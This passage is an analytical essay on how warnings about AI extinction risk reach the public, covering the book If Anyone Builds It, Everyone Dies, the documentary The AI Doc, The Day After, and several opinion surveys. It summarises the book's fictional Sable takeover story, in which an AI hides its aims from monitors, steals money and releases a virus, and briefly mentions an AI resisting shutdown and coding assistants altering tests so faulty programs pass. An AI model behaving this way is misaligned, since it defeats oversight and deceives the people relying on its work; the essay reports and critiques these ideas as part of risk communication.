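Some advisers want people who fear superintelligence to talk instead about lost jobs, deepfakes or terrorists using chatbots. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the book's website, Soares argues that this is likely to backfire. He says that someone who argues for a concern they privately consider secondary will sound slightly off, and listeners will decide that the speaker is confused or hiding something. Rules against deepfakes also would not stop a company from building superintelligence. He doesn't think there is time to lead the public in stages from familiar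 problems to superintelligence.

He also believes that people respond better to the blunt version. At one dinner, people worried about AI raised the possibility of AI-assisted terrorism, and an elected official replied that his own fears were far worse. He was thinking of AI systems that improve themselves, become superintelligent and wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The story is a good example of advocates underestimating their audience, but the official had already accepted the argument, so it has little bearing on people who have never listened to that argument.

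In a mid-2025 post, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares adds that if an advocate seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, listeners will treat the belief as shameful. He uses "courage" to mean naming the real problem, which he thinks an advocate can do politely, while telling a senator they are free to disagree.

Soares's main evidence was the response to advance copies. He and Yudkowsky wrote to famous strangers, including Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, and few replied. Most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised the book in private. The two also approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said there was no time. Soares calls the overall response "pretty solid evidence" that people are ready to hear about the danger. The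 national security result is striking, but these professionals think about threats for a living and agreed to look at a book about one. The celebrities who didn't reply may be more like the members of the public who avoid the subject.

Soares advised a friend who helped draft SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction. The California bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened it before passing it, and the governor then vetoed it. The friend concluded that an even milder bill might have survived. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary regulation of a young industry, since nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He concedes that the same events fit both conclusions.

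His argument from honesty does not depend on any of this, but it applies only to advocates who believe the title's claim. An advocate who puts the risk at one in ten would mislead people by using the title, and one who worries most about jobs is not hiding anything by talking about them.

### Gods, chatbots and a fictional takeover

Yudkowsky and Soares open many of their chapters with parables, which they hope will convey some points more simply. *Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2025), quotes one at length. In it, life on Earth is a game between gods, each of whom sponsors a family of species. About two million years ago, the god of the hominids announces that the game is nearly won.

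The other gods can't see why. The scorpion-god points out that hominids have no armour, claws or poison. The smallpox-god can kill them, and the whale-god's animals have bigger brains. When the hominid-god predicts that these creatures will walk on the moon, the redwood-god asks where in their bodies the rocket fuel will come from. It thinks a species could reach space only by evolving a metabolism that refines fuel, a tall, narrow shape and a hard shell to survive the vacuum. A bacteria-god, who has been playing for billions of years, says that brains have not been much of an advantage so far.

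Readers know how the game ends, so they can see the redwood-god's mistake. Its reasoning is careful and fits every species it has watched, but it considers only what a body can do, and humans also gained power from things they built, such as rockets. The authors want readers to recognize the same mistake in someone who asks how a computer program without hands could hurt anybody. A god who understood what brains could do might have bet on the hominids without being able to describe an oil refinery, which helps explain how the authors can be confident of the outcome but vague about the route.

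The parable is clever persuasion because the gods look foolish and the reader belongs to the winning species, so nobody has to feel stupid or frightened to follow it. However, its force comes from hindsight. Many people find it hard to imagine that a more intelligent newcomer could win by unforeseen means, and the parable makes this easier. But it gives no reason to think that an AI would want to win, or that humans, who can inspect and regulate what they build, would be as helpless as the redwoods.

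Other stories are about what an AI would want. A participant in *IABIED misc discussion thread*, on LessWrong, describes a parable about intelligent aliens who care deeply about the exact number of stones in their nests. The book's authors comment that most species would not choose homes with a large prime number of stones, and that this is as easy to predict as a lottery ticket losing. They apply the same reasoning to AI, for which human concerns would be one odd preference among countless possible ones.

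The book also describes Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, which the authors call unrealistically simple, a superintelligent Mink cages people and forces them to chat with constant delight. With one complication, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills the humans. With more, it prefers strings of nonsense or angry partners. The versions get deliberately sillier because the authors think nobody could guess beforehand what such training would produce. Alexander thought this part of the argument was remarkably well done, but wondered whether it addressed the step that most people doubt.

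The longest story, which takes up three chapters, is about an AI called Sable. It learns to think in terms its monitors don't recognize, and hides its aims in the version its makers release to the public. Copies of Sable find one another, steal cryptocurrency, rent computers and recruit helpers, some of whom believe Sable is their boyfriend. Sable then releases a virus that feels like a mild cold and causes cancer a month later. Desperate for cures, humanity gives Sable enormous computing power, which it uses to become superintelligent, and people die because it no longer needs them.

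The story gives readers a sequence of events to picture, rather than just the claim that a cleverer machine would win. Reviewers found this the weakest part. Alexander called it "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi" and observed that every twist gives readers another chance to think it sounds crazy. Kraus found it engaging, but did not believe that a team with such a powerful model would skip serious safety tests, or that nobody would suspect an AI during a years-long plague.

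*The title is reasonable* (Raemon, 2025) defends the story on the grounds that it relies only on technologies with some existing example, and that at several points it lists many things Sable could try, so ruling out a few would not stop Sable. This is a sound reply to someone checking the logic, but a casual reader is more likely to judge whether the whole story feels real. Research on narrative persuasion gives little guidance here, because its best results come from stories that create sympathy for a character, and Sable is hardly sympathetic.

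### Sales, reviews and missing measurements

The book went on sale in the United States on 16 September 2025 and in Britain two days later. MIRI (2025) reported in a year-end appeal to donors that it reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Mowshowitz recorded an early eighth place in nonfiction on Apple Books and average ratings of 4.8 on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads. The publisher's description in the library app Libby lists it among the best books of 2025 chosen by *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian*, and among Booklist's Editors' Choices. The authors' media appearances included *The Ezra Klein Show*, Sam Harris's *Making Sense* and the YouTuber Hank Green's channel, and MIRI puts the total audience at millions of views.

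Supporters helped produce some of these figures. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares asked LessWrong's readers to order early, because advance orders count towards first-week sales and so towards the bestseller rank. MIRI offered two online events with the authors to people who ordered early. This was not improper, and a high rank does bring in new readers. But strong first-week sales partly reflect how well MIRI had organized people who already agreed with it. MIRI says that producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned.

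The figures also don't separate people who avoid the subject from everyone else. People who buy a book with this title have chosen to engage, and people who rate it usually have too. A view of an interview might come from someone new to the argument or from a fan who has already heard it several times. Even *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* comes from someone who was already following a blog that discusses AI. The reviewer had not thought much about AI risk, picked up the book after reading Alexander's review, and then found LessWrong's regulars wondering how outsiders were responding.

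The title reaches more people than the book does. Alexander mentions the view that a book is "a ritual object used to power a media blitz", whose real effect is to fix a paragraph or so in the public mind. On that view the title is a good choice, because its six words contain the whole warning and hint at the remedy, which is not to build it. People can read it in a shop window before deciding to look away. How they will then react is unknown, though some may be curious and others may laugh. Some campaigners expect such a title to trigger defences against the thought of death, but the evidence for that mechanism is poor.

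Professional reviewers disagreed even about whether the book was pleasant to read. A critic for *The Times*, quoted on the publisher's page, found it readable and in places like a thriller. Transformer's *Book Review* was sympathetic to the warning but called the book "such a chore to read". *The end is nigh* (2025), in The Spectator Australia, called it partly "third-rate sci-fi". Collier, in *More Was Possible*, thought it more accessible than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing and "marginally less condescending", but also less coherent, with examples that did not quite make sense. Alexander complained about Sable but would still recommend the book to ordinary people as an introduction.

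Collier added that she could not guess whether people new to the debate would find the book convincing. Her reservation is sensible, since the public, unlike reviewers, doesn't have to finish it. Even people who enjoy the book may not become more worried. Johnson (2026), a reader outside the field, found it easy and enjoyable in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*, but the review's subtitle is about why AI doom is less visceral than nuclear war.

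No one seems to have published a measurement of how the book, its advertising or its title affected the opinions of readers or the wider public. A survey of a Harvard audience covered people who had agreed to hear the argument, so it doesn't answer that question. MIRI wrote in its appeal that it was early to assess the book's impact, and that it needed someone whose job would be to measure which messages worked. Its impressions were that mainstream reports on the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, that strangers and friends seemed more aware of the issue, and that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. These impressions may be accurate, but plenty of other AI news in 2025 could have had the same effect.

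The promoters have had at least one easy chance to find out more. In September 2026, on the book's first anniversary, they announced a giveaway of 1,000 e-books on LessWrong and invited people to send copies to friends and relatives. If more people had asked for copies than there were to give, a lottery and a short survey some months later would have let the promoters compare people who got the book with people who didn't.

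The authors suggest that frightened readers talk to people, protest and vote, and PauseAI held readings in four countries to recruit support for a treaty. The last pages are about living with the threat. According to BJGP Life's *If anyone builds it everyone dies*, an article for family doctors, the authors quote C. S. Lewis's advice from 1948 that the atomic bomb, if it comes, should find people "doing sensible and human things". This advice is close to Howe's idea that people can learn to bear the fear, but only readers who reach the end of the book will see it.

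### How certain to sound

Alexander's theory is that many people dismiss the argument with poor reasons because they decide it is false before looking for reasons. The danger is not obviously real, and taking it seriously would mean changing everything, which would be inconvenient. He admits to treating warnings about falling sperm counts the same way. He defends the habit up to a point, because it has prevented many drastic responses to disasters that never came. He suggests that a persuasive book might therefore spend less time on why AI is dangerous and more on why this warning deserves an exception. Critics of MIRI think that near-certainty makes the exception harder to grant.

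Before the book had a title, a reader named Seth, commenting on Howe's essay, urged MIRI not to tell people that "if we build it we all die". He warned that opponents would mock the speakers as liars or as fools who overrated their own knowledge, and that the conversation would move from the danger to the speakers' arrogance. He proposed saying that some experts put the risk near 99% and others near 1%, that humanity therefore does not know whether superintelligence is safe, and that nobody should build it without a very good case that it is. He thought most people would find this alarming enough, and would trust it more because it did not rest on one man's opinion.

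A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that the sentence would hold even if the technical problem were not hard, because companies were on course to build superintelligence before anyone had solved it. The employee added that MIRI had never claimed to speak for the experts as a group, and that it would be dishonest for its leaders to say "we're really not sure" when they were sure. Seth answered that accurately reporting what experts think is as honest as reporting one's own view, and that by "we" he meant humanity.

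Both were right about honesty. A speaker can truthfully say "I expect this to kill everyone" and then "many experts disagree with me, and none of them can show that it is safe". The employee mentioned that MIRI's drafts already cited experts with lower estimates. But a book cover has room for only one of the two statements, and the two sides still disagreed about which should come first.

Publication revived the argument. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once gave a journalist a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI, and calls such confidence premature because we don't yet know how hard it is to control a superintelligence, whether one could defeat humanity or what will happen before anyone builds one. But Kraus considers even a "small" chance of extinction too high. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, commented under Raemon's post that many readers would rightly "bounce off"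 the book's overconfidence. He found it far from obvious that most possible AIs would not care about people, as the book claims, since human concepts are so prominent in today's language models. He argued that a risk above 20% would be much easier to defend than one above 98% and would justify many of the same measures. He still thought the book probably did more good than harm.

Raemon answers that critics overlook the "if". Yudkowsky and Soares set no date for superintelligence, and their claim covers only systems that could defeat humanity and are built with roughly today's understanding of AI. Someone who expects that understanding to improve greatly before such systems are built does not contradict them. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, objected that they plainly mean something broader, that the world is on course for this outcome unless it stops. He is surely right that the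 public will read the title that way, since few people will stop to ask what "it" covers.

Neither side produced evidence from ordinary readers. The nearest thing is a blurb by Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the US Defense Department's Joint AI Center. He doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction, but he conceded that this might be a failure of imagination and called for prudent steps against the worst outcomes. The book's certainty didn't convince him, but it didn't put him off either. Research on fear appeals gives the critics some indirect support, because very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones, though stating a high probability is not the same as causing a high level of fear.

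A more modest claim also has its dangers. One commenter on Soares's post noted that people are constantly told to take some small chance seriously because the consequences would be enormous, and have learned to ignore this argument. Soares agreed that the argument does damage, and said that hardly anyone who has studied the matter thinks the chance is tiny. Seth's wording avoids the problem if listeners take "nobody knows" as a reason to stop, but they could equally take it as permission to wait. A MIRI employee defending the book on the Effective Altruism Forum nevertheless made nearly the same case as Seth, writing that ordinary people tend to be alarmed to learn that experts are split over whether an invention will kill everyone.

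In the online supplement, which Raemon quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the title is not meant to convey "complete certitude". They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink a vial of poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save them. People do talk that way in emergencies, but the friend can see the vial and knows what poison is. A stranger who passes an advertisement for the book may see no danger in AI, and is unlikely to visit a website to find out how literally to take the title.

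## A father-to-be makes a film: The AI Doc

Yudkowsky also appears in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 2026 documentary that presents his warning within the story of Daniel Roher, whose wife is pregnant. Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed the film with Charlie Tyrell. The producers included Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang, who made *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, and Ted Tremper, who came from comedy and journalism.

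The producers had reluctant viewers in mind. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, Tremper says that most people want to hear one thing about AI so that they never have to think about it again. Kwan wanted a film that any parent or neighbour could follow and that would end in time for dinner. The Center, a nonprofit that campaigns for more humane technology, was not a neutral host, because its co-founders, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, appear in the film and their talks with Kwan and Wang led to it.

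### A question anyone can answer

Roher told the audience at the premiere in January 2026 that he refused with an expletive when the producers approached him. Silverstein (2026) reports in *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* that both directors were expecting children, who were born a week apart. Kwan says the team needed a single story because AI affects so much that you could make a million films about it. A couple waiting for a baby seemed a good parallel to humanity creating something without knowing how it will turn out.

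The pregnancy also led Roher to ask his interviewees whether they would have a child now. In clips that Inskeep (2026) broadcast in *Expert talks about the Pentagon's use of artificial intelligence*, the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks says he would rather wait until "this critical period" is over. Yudkowsky says he would want a family in a world other than this one. Sam Altman, who was about to become a father, says he isn't scared. Another interviewee calls this the best time in human history to have a child.

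Viewers need no technical knowledge to understand these answers. A stated probability of extinction is easy to dismiss, but a researcher who puts off having children appears to believe what he says. The answers are still poor evidence about the danger, because they also depend on temperament and on how much people think a short life is worth. In *Movie Review*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes extinction seriously but still sides with the optimists about having children, because he thinks children are better off with whatever time they get than never existing.

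Viewers may also hear more in an answer than the speaker said. Fortune (2026) reported that Yudkowsky advises against bringing any more children into the world, but according to Mowshowitz, the worried interviewees speak only for themselves and don't try to dissuade anyone from having children.

### Paintings, puppets and plain explanations

The team spoke to about 140 people before filming and put more than 40 of them on camera. Tremper had to cut over 3,300 pages of transcripts down to 104 minutes. The filmmakers mostly left out breaking news and concentrated on how AI works and what drives the people building it, because those subjects would date more slowly. They had planned to finish in nine months but took two and a half years.

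The explanations are for people who know nothing about the field. Jeffrey Ladish, a safety researcher, explains that an AI with an ordinary goal, such as fetching coffee, might seek power or resist being switched off because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. He adds that an AI could harm people without hating them, just as road builders destroy an anthill in their way without hating the ants. Mowshowitz could not remember hearing the word "alignment" in the film, though it is the field's usual term for making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

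Kwan wanted the film to look warmer than a standard technology documentary. Roher paints constantly, partly to cope with ADHD, and Tyrell is known for stop-motion animation with everyday objects, so they gave the film a handmade look. They animated an "anxiety mountain" and Roher's conversations with his wife, the filmmaker Caroline Lindy. These scenes give viewers a rest from experts talking to a camera and keep the couple's story going between explanations.

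As evidence that this worked, Tremper cites his 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop. After watching the film, he could explain how the technology works and where he thought it was going. That is a good result for a difficult subject, though a producer's father has more reason than most viewers to keep watching. Film Festival Today's *SXSW Review* (2026) noted that the film has so many experts that it can be hard to keep track of who is saying what.

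### How Roher becomes an "apocaloptimist"

Roher begins by asking what AI is and soon hears that it might kill everyone. He goes home and unloads this on his pregnant wife, who tells him to find some hope. He then asks whether there is a way to be an optimist.

Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE Foundation and one of the film's optimists, points out how much good technology has done so far. Other optimists promise a personal tutor for every student, a doctor in every home and much longer lives. Harris agrees that such benefits are possible, but says in the podcast that they don't cancel the danger, because a cancer drug can't stop a biological weapon, but a biological weapon could leave a society unable to benefit from the drug.

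Critics such as the linguist Emily Bender and the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru then discuss present problems, including deepfakes, inequality and the electricity and water that data centres use. Harris describes a narrow path between letting everybody build whatever they like and stopping altogether. Finally, Roher interviews the leaders of AI companies, including Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, but none of these three can reassure him.

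Then his son is born. Roher's father tells him he can only control what he can control, and the film appears to be ending on footage of babies. Lindy asks whether he really means to finish on a "Kumbaya" moment, according to Reeling Reviews' *The AI Doc*. The film continues for another ten to fifteen minutes, in which Roher urges viewers to push for regulation.

Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, supplies the word "apocaloptimist" in the film. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* describes the position as accepting that AI is dangerous but believing that people can still decide how it develops. In terms of the extended parallel process model, this position combines a serious threat with some efficacy.

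Mowshowitz reads the middle of the film as a search for a way to stop panicking, whatever the truth may be. He takes the title to describe how Roher became an apocaloptimist and why he wanted to be one, not to argue that the position is correct. On this reading, the film is about avoidance. Howe admitted in his essay that he felt drawn to apathy, but Roher gives in to a similar temptation on camera. A viewer who wants to hear that everything will be fine can watch him ask for that reassurance, enjoy it for a while and find that it doesn't last. This seems kinder to such a viewer than a lecture, although they could remember only the comforting half.

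### The case for a family story

Kwan hopes the film will be a "safe place" for people who haven't wanted to engage with AI. He says everyone who joined the project went through a kind of grief for the future they had expected, and that viewers can go through it together in a cinema. Strangers at test screenings said they were glad to have seen it with other people. A journalist who watched it alone told Kwan and Wang he wished he'd had someone to talk to afterwards.

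Raskin, who has worked on the subject for years, admits that parts of him still hide from it because it is so big. At the premiere he saw people cry, laugh and gasp, and he left with renewed commitment. His reaction is evidence that shared emotion can encourage someone who already cares. We can't tell from a festival audience whether it also works on people who would not have bought a ticket.

Tremper calls the film a "first date", meaning that it only has to make people willing to hear more. Wang first worried about AI because of its demand for energy, since he already cared about the environment, and he thinks a parent, a teacher or a truck driver may start from an equally valid concern. On this view, the child gives the film a starting point that nearly everyone understands. In *‘The A.I. Doc’ Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI*, Garrett thought the film, despite its flaws, might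 have found a way to let "average folks" grapple with such high stakes.

Research on narrative persuasion gives the approach some support, since warnings about extinction usually lack characters and the film has Roher and his son. His admission that he is out of his depth may also earn the trust of people who are tired of experts. Mowshowitz thinks the film succeeded with such different viewers because Roher is plainly sincere. Rob Bensinger of MIRI recommended it highly, and Beff Jezos, a leading voice among those who want faster AI development, called it fairly balanced. But both men already had strong opinions, and there is no sign that either changed his mind.

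### Soft questions and a late request

TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) argues that the same device spoils the film. The critic complains that the film keeps returning to Roher's face and his worried voice-over, which reduces an issue affecting everybody to calming one father. The critic also objects that the film gives company leaders as much credence as their critics, although the leaders stand to make a fortune if people adopt AI quickly.

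Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, liked the personal angle but wanted Roher to ask the optimists harder questions about money. Tallerico notes that they promise tutors and doctors for all, but life-changing technology has rarely reached everyone. Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* argues that the film "absorbs the panic" about AI when it should have investigated it, and that Roher should have pressed the people predicting disaster. Both complaints can be true, since Roher is gentle with almost everyone.

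Roher is gentle with the executives. He and Altman congratulate each other on starting families. Altman acknowledges that the situation is frightening, and says OpenAI will make AI safe by releasing and testing systems step by step and by using its lead over competitors. Mowshowitz agrees that Roher "did not grill the CEOs" and thinks he was right not to, because Roher lacks the technical knowledge for hard questions and a friendly interviewer keeps people talking. This is a fair defence for technical questions. But asking how much money Altman stands to make from a product he calls frightening takes no technical knowledge, and viewers new to the subject have little else to help them decide whom to trust.

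Roher ends the film by asking people to call their representatives in Congress and to support an international treaty, and he gives a link. The complaint that viewers leave without a clear course of action is therefore only partly right, though TheWrap calls the ending an "unproductive, generic takeaway". But Roher can't give viewers much reason to think that this will work. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replied to the ending that the national security establishment will go on making the final decisions. Even eDiscovery Today's *The AI Doc* (2026), which was enthusiastic about the film, listed international cooperation and public pressure among its proposed steps and joked that world peace might be easier.

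### Tickets, streaming and a movement

The film opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026 and took $646,020 in its first weekend, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026). Takings fell by 61% the following weekend, and the total after two weeks was $1,271,825. If a ticket cost $12 on average, about 106,000 people went, or roughly one American in 3,000. At that price, cinemas sold an average of fewer than 70 tickets each over the three days of the first weekend, so many viewers must have sat among empty seats.

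Streaming could have reached far more people, including some who would never pay to see a documentary about AI. The film became available to rent or buy on 14 April, and When to Stream's *The AI Doc* (2026) announced that it would join Peacock on 15 May. Moore's *Sundance Documentary ‘The AI Doc’* (2026) reported that Netflix would carry it in the United States for ten months from 15 September. None of the services seems to have published viewing figures.

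Supporters prepared resources for viewers who wanted to do something. The Center for Humane Technology wrote a discussion guide for friends and families, which it promoted in *"The AI Doc" Opens Friday*. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc* is a web page that invites people who have finished the film to join the organization's "Human Movement". It sets out seven principles, including safety testing, a duty of care, protection of meaningful work and internationally agreed limits. None mentions extinction. MIRI's *The AI Doc* (2026) answers viewers' questions and is as blunt about extinction as the organization usually is, so a viewer's next step depends a good deal on which page they find.

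The clearest case of organized action came from the filmmakers. While making the film, Kwan and Wang saw that their industry was unprepared and helped start the Creators Coalition on AI. They brought together union leaders to discuss what AI might do to jobs in film. Raskin presents this as a model for teachers and lawyers who feel powerless alone. It is a sensible model, but Kwan and Wang were well-connected producers who had spent years on the subject, unlike someone who has only watched one documentary.

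Nobody appears to have measured the film's effects on concern, salience or mobilization. No published survey questioned viewers before and after the film, compared them with people who had not seen it, or checked later whether they had called anyone. The Human Movement has not reported how many of its members joined through the film.

Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026) reports that after a well-attended screening at the college on 28 May, a panel of professors agreed that the film amplified the hype and anxiety that help AI companies attract investment. When a student asked what graduates could do as they entered a job market shaped by AI, Roopika Risam, who chairs film and media studies, advised them to build strong relationships with other people. Kwan had wanted the film to start conversations, and it did, but the reported discussion was mostly about inequality,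 work and loneliness, with little about survival.

### The precedent of The Day After

Harris and Raskin had been saying for some years that AI needed its own version of *The Day After*, a television drama that shows a nuclear attack and its aftermath in Kansas. The American network ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’*, puts the audience at about 100 million. The broadcast reached 46% of American homes with a television, and 62% of those that had a set switched on. In its two weeks, *The AI Doc* sold about one ticket for every thousand people who watched *The Day After*.

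In the podcast, Raskin recalls that the film left President Ronald Reagan "greatly depressed" and determined to prevent a nuclear war. Harris adds that Reagan and his Soviet counterpart signed a treaty in 1987 to begin cutting their arsenals. He believes the film contributed to this change, though he doesn't claim it was the only cause.

Raskin left out the deterrent. In the longer excerpt from the diary entry printed by Mental Floss, Reagan concluded that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent and to see there is never a nuclear war". A supporter of the arms build-up could have written the same sentence. Reagan had also received a screening copy before the broadcast, so whatever effect the film had on him did not come through public pressure. Yet Harris expects *The AI Doc* to create such pressure. In a podcast quoted in Netflix Junkie's *The Next ‘Social Dilemma’* (2026),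 he says that creating "global public pressure" is the way to bring about change.

Researchers did survey the public in 1983, so this broadcast tests Harris's idea better than most films do. For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) conducted random nationwide telephone surveys before and after the film on the same evening. Little else could have changed opinion in those few hours, so a shift would have been fairly easy to attribute to the film. Many people had expected a substantial shift, and the paper's subtitle calls the results "unexpected". Overpeck's history concludes that the broadcast drew many people into the debate but had little impact on opinion about a nuclear freeze, a proposal for both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals.

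For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. The study was quasi-experimental. Viewers were not randomly assigned to watch the film, so they may have differed from people who chose not to. But the researchers asked about things that opinion polls often miss, including the salience of nuclear war and whether people believed their own political actions could help prevent it. They wrote that their results contradicted the impression left by reports of several polls.

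The two sets of findings are compatible. A film can make people think and talk about nuclear war without changing their minds about a particular policy, especially when politicians have argued about that policy for years and most people have already taken a side. A film about AI may change minds more easily, since fewer people have settled opinions about it. But people who had no opinion before may have no obvious way to act on a new worry, whereas in 1983 there was already a large nuclear freeze movement to join.

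Steyaert (1985) predicted that *The Day After* would make viewers less inclined to work against nuclear war, because it would frighten them without showing a clear way to remove the threat. He tested this on 63 undergraduates, comparing viewers with nonviewers before and after the film. The sample was too small to reveal anything but a large difference. Lindy's objection to the "Kumbaya" ending gave Roher's audience at least some answer to the problem Steyaert raised.

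None of this shows that the broadcast led to lasting action. A telephone survey on the night of the film can't show what people believed a month later, and people who believe political action helps may not take any. The treaty came four years later, after much else had changed, including the Soviet leadership.

Harris has also said he hopes the film will be like *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary about Al Gore's campaign on climate change. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, say that it and *The Day After* each made an issue more prominent and mobilized the public. They cite two studies of Gore's film but give no designs, effect sizes or follow-up periods, so readers can't tell from the paper whether viewers stayed worried or changed what they did. Harris's other example is *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 film about social media in which he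 appeared. He says 150 million people saw it and credits it with helping to bring about bans on social media for children under 16, though parents and teachers had plenty of other reasons to want those bans.

### Bombed cities and living memory

Trippenbach and colleagues believe that *The Day After* changed public opinion, but they don't think a film about extinction from AI could do the same. They argue that people in 1983 could imagine nuclear war. Schoolchildren had seen photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions of people had lived through the firebombing of cities in Europe and Asia. People engage more readily with information they can relate to themselves. Audiences could connect *The Day After* to something they or their parents remembered, but nobody has a memory of losing control of a superintelligence.

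Kwan describes a related difficulty with his own film, which is that AI could go wrong in so many ways that no single image can represent the danger. Nuclear war, by contrast, has one basic worst case that a director can show on screen, and everyone who sees it can agree that they don't want it.

The argument from memory is weaker for the audience that researchers surveyed. Those viewers were Americans, whose mainland cities had not been bombed, and more than half of the population had been born after 1945. Most of them knew about ruined cities from photographs and films, as people today know about rogue machines from *The Terminator*, though the photographs showed real events. ABC also helped make the danger personal by showing the destruction of a part of Kansas that looked like home to much of its audience.

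Roher tries to make AI personal with a baby, which conveys the stakes but not the danger itself. A viewer can easily picture his son and what it would mean to lose him, but may still have no idea what would happen to him. *The Day After* is a discouraging precedent, because it showed a danger everyone could picture to an audience about a thousand times larger than Roher's in cinemas, yet opinion on the nuclear freeze hardly moved.

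## What happens when people agree to hear the argument

No one has published a measurement of how Howe's essay, the book or the film affected their audiences. Four small projects have presented the case for existential risk to people and recorded their answers. The results look very different. In one project, about four-fifths of readers said they had become more concerned. In another, the average estimate of the danger rose by about one percentage point. Much of the gap comes from who took part and what the researchers asked them.

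### An hour with Nate Soares

On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at the Harvard Science Center about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, talked for 35 more with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. According to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), he began with mad scientists who breed highly intelligent razor crabs and plan to let them run factories and weapons. People might laugh, he said, but they should worry well before the crabs win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as AI models had. He also described coding assistants that, when asked to fix a program, change the tests so the faulty program passes. Kestin raised objections he had collected beforehand, including that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human goals better than earlier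 kinds of AI would have.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous polls of the audience before and after the event. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies went largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times.

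The rise in the median estimate from 50% to 70% overstates how much opinions changed. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median is the answer of the 45th person when all 89 are ordered by their estimates, and each answer is recorded as the midpoint of its range. Once enough people had crossed 60%, the 45th person's answer fell in the 60–80% range instead of the 40–60% range. The ranges also don't show how far each person moved, since a change from 59% to 61% is recorded the same way as one from 41% to 79%.

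People who knew less about the subject raised their estimates more. Of the 15 who had heard "a little" about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. The average rise was 10 points among the 31 with moderate familiarity and 3 among the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers ended up more worried than the experts and were not just catching up with better-informed people.

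However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who found much of the talk surprising may have concluded that they had known little beforehand, which would produce some of the same pattern. Confidence also rose most among the newcomers, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. That may be right, but listening to a fluent speaker for an hour can also make people more confident than what they learned justifies.

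### News reports and bare arguments

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of threats to humanity, tested material that people might come across in ordinary life. In December 2022 it recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and ran ten surveys of 50 people, each with a different article or video. The items included a short Vox explainer, two articles from the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warnings and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, reports that the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

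The group repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven new items. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* reports an increase for all seven. The largest, 11 points, followed Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a shutdown. Another *TIME* article, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, raised the average by only about 4 points. Readers' trust in the magazine can't explain the difference, since both articles appeared there. Yudkowsky's article was blunter and did better, which mildly supports Soares's view that advocates should say the worst plainly. But only 50 people read each article, so the gap could be due to chance, and the articles differ in much besides bluntness.

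Opinions on policy also changed. Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports that the share of respondents who supported a six-month pause in training the most powerful models rose from 24% to 39%.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace, 2024) describes four polls, covering about 570 Americans in all, by the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace and Nathan Young had written up the main arguments for AI risk and wanted to know whether the ones they found weakest would also fail with the public. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated again. The arguments were not attributed to a newspaper or celebrity. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65%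 gave the same answer. The real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 points on average.

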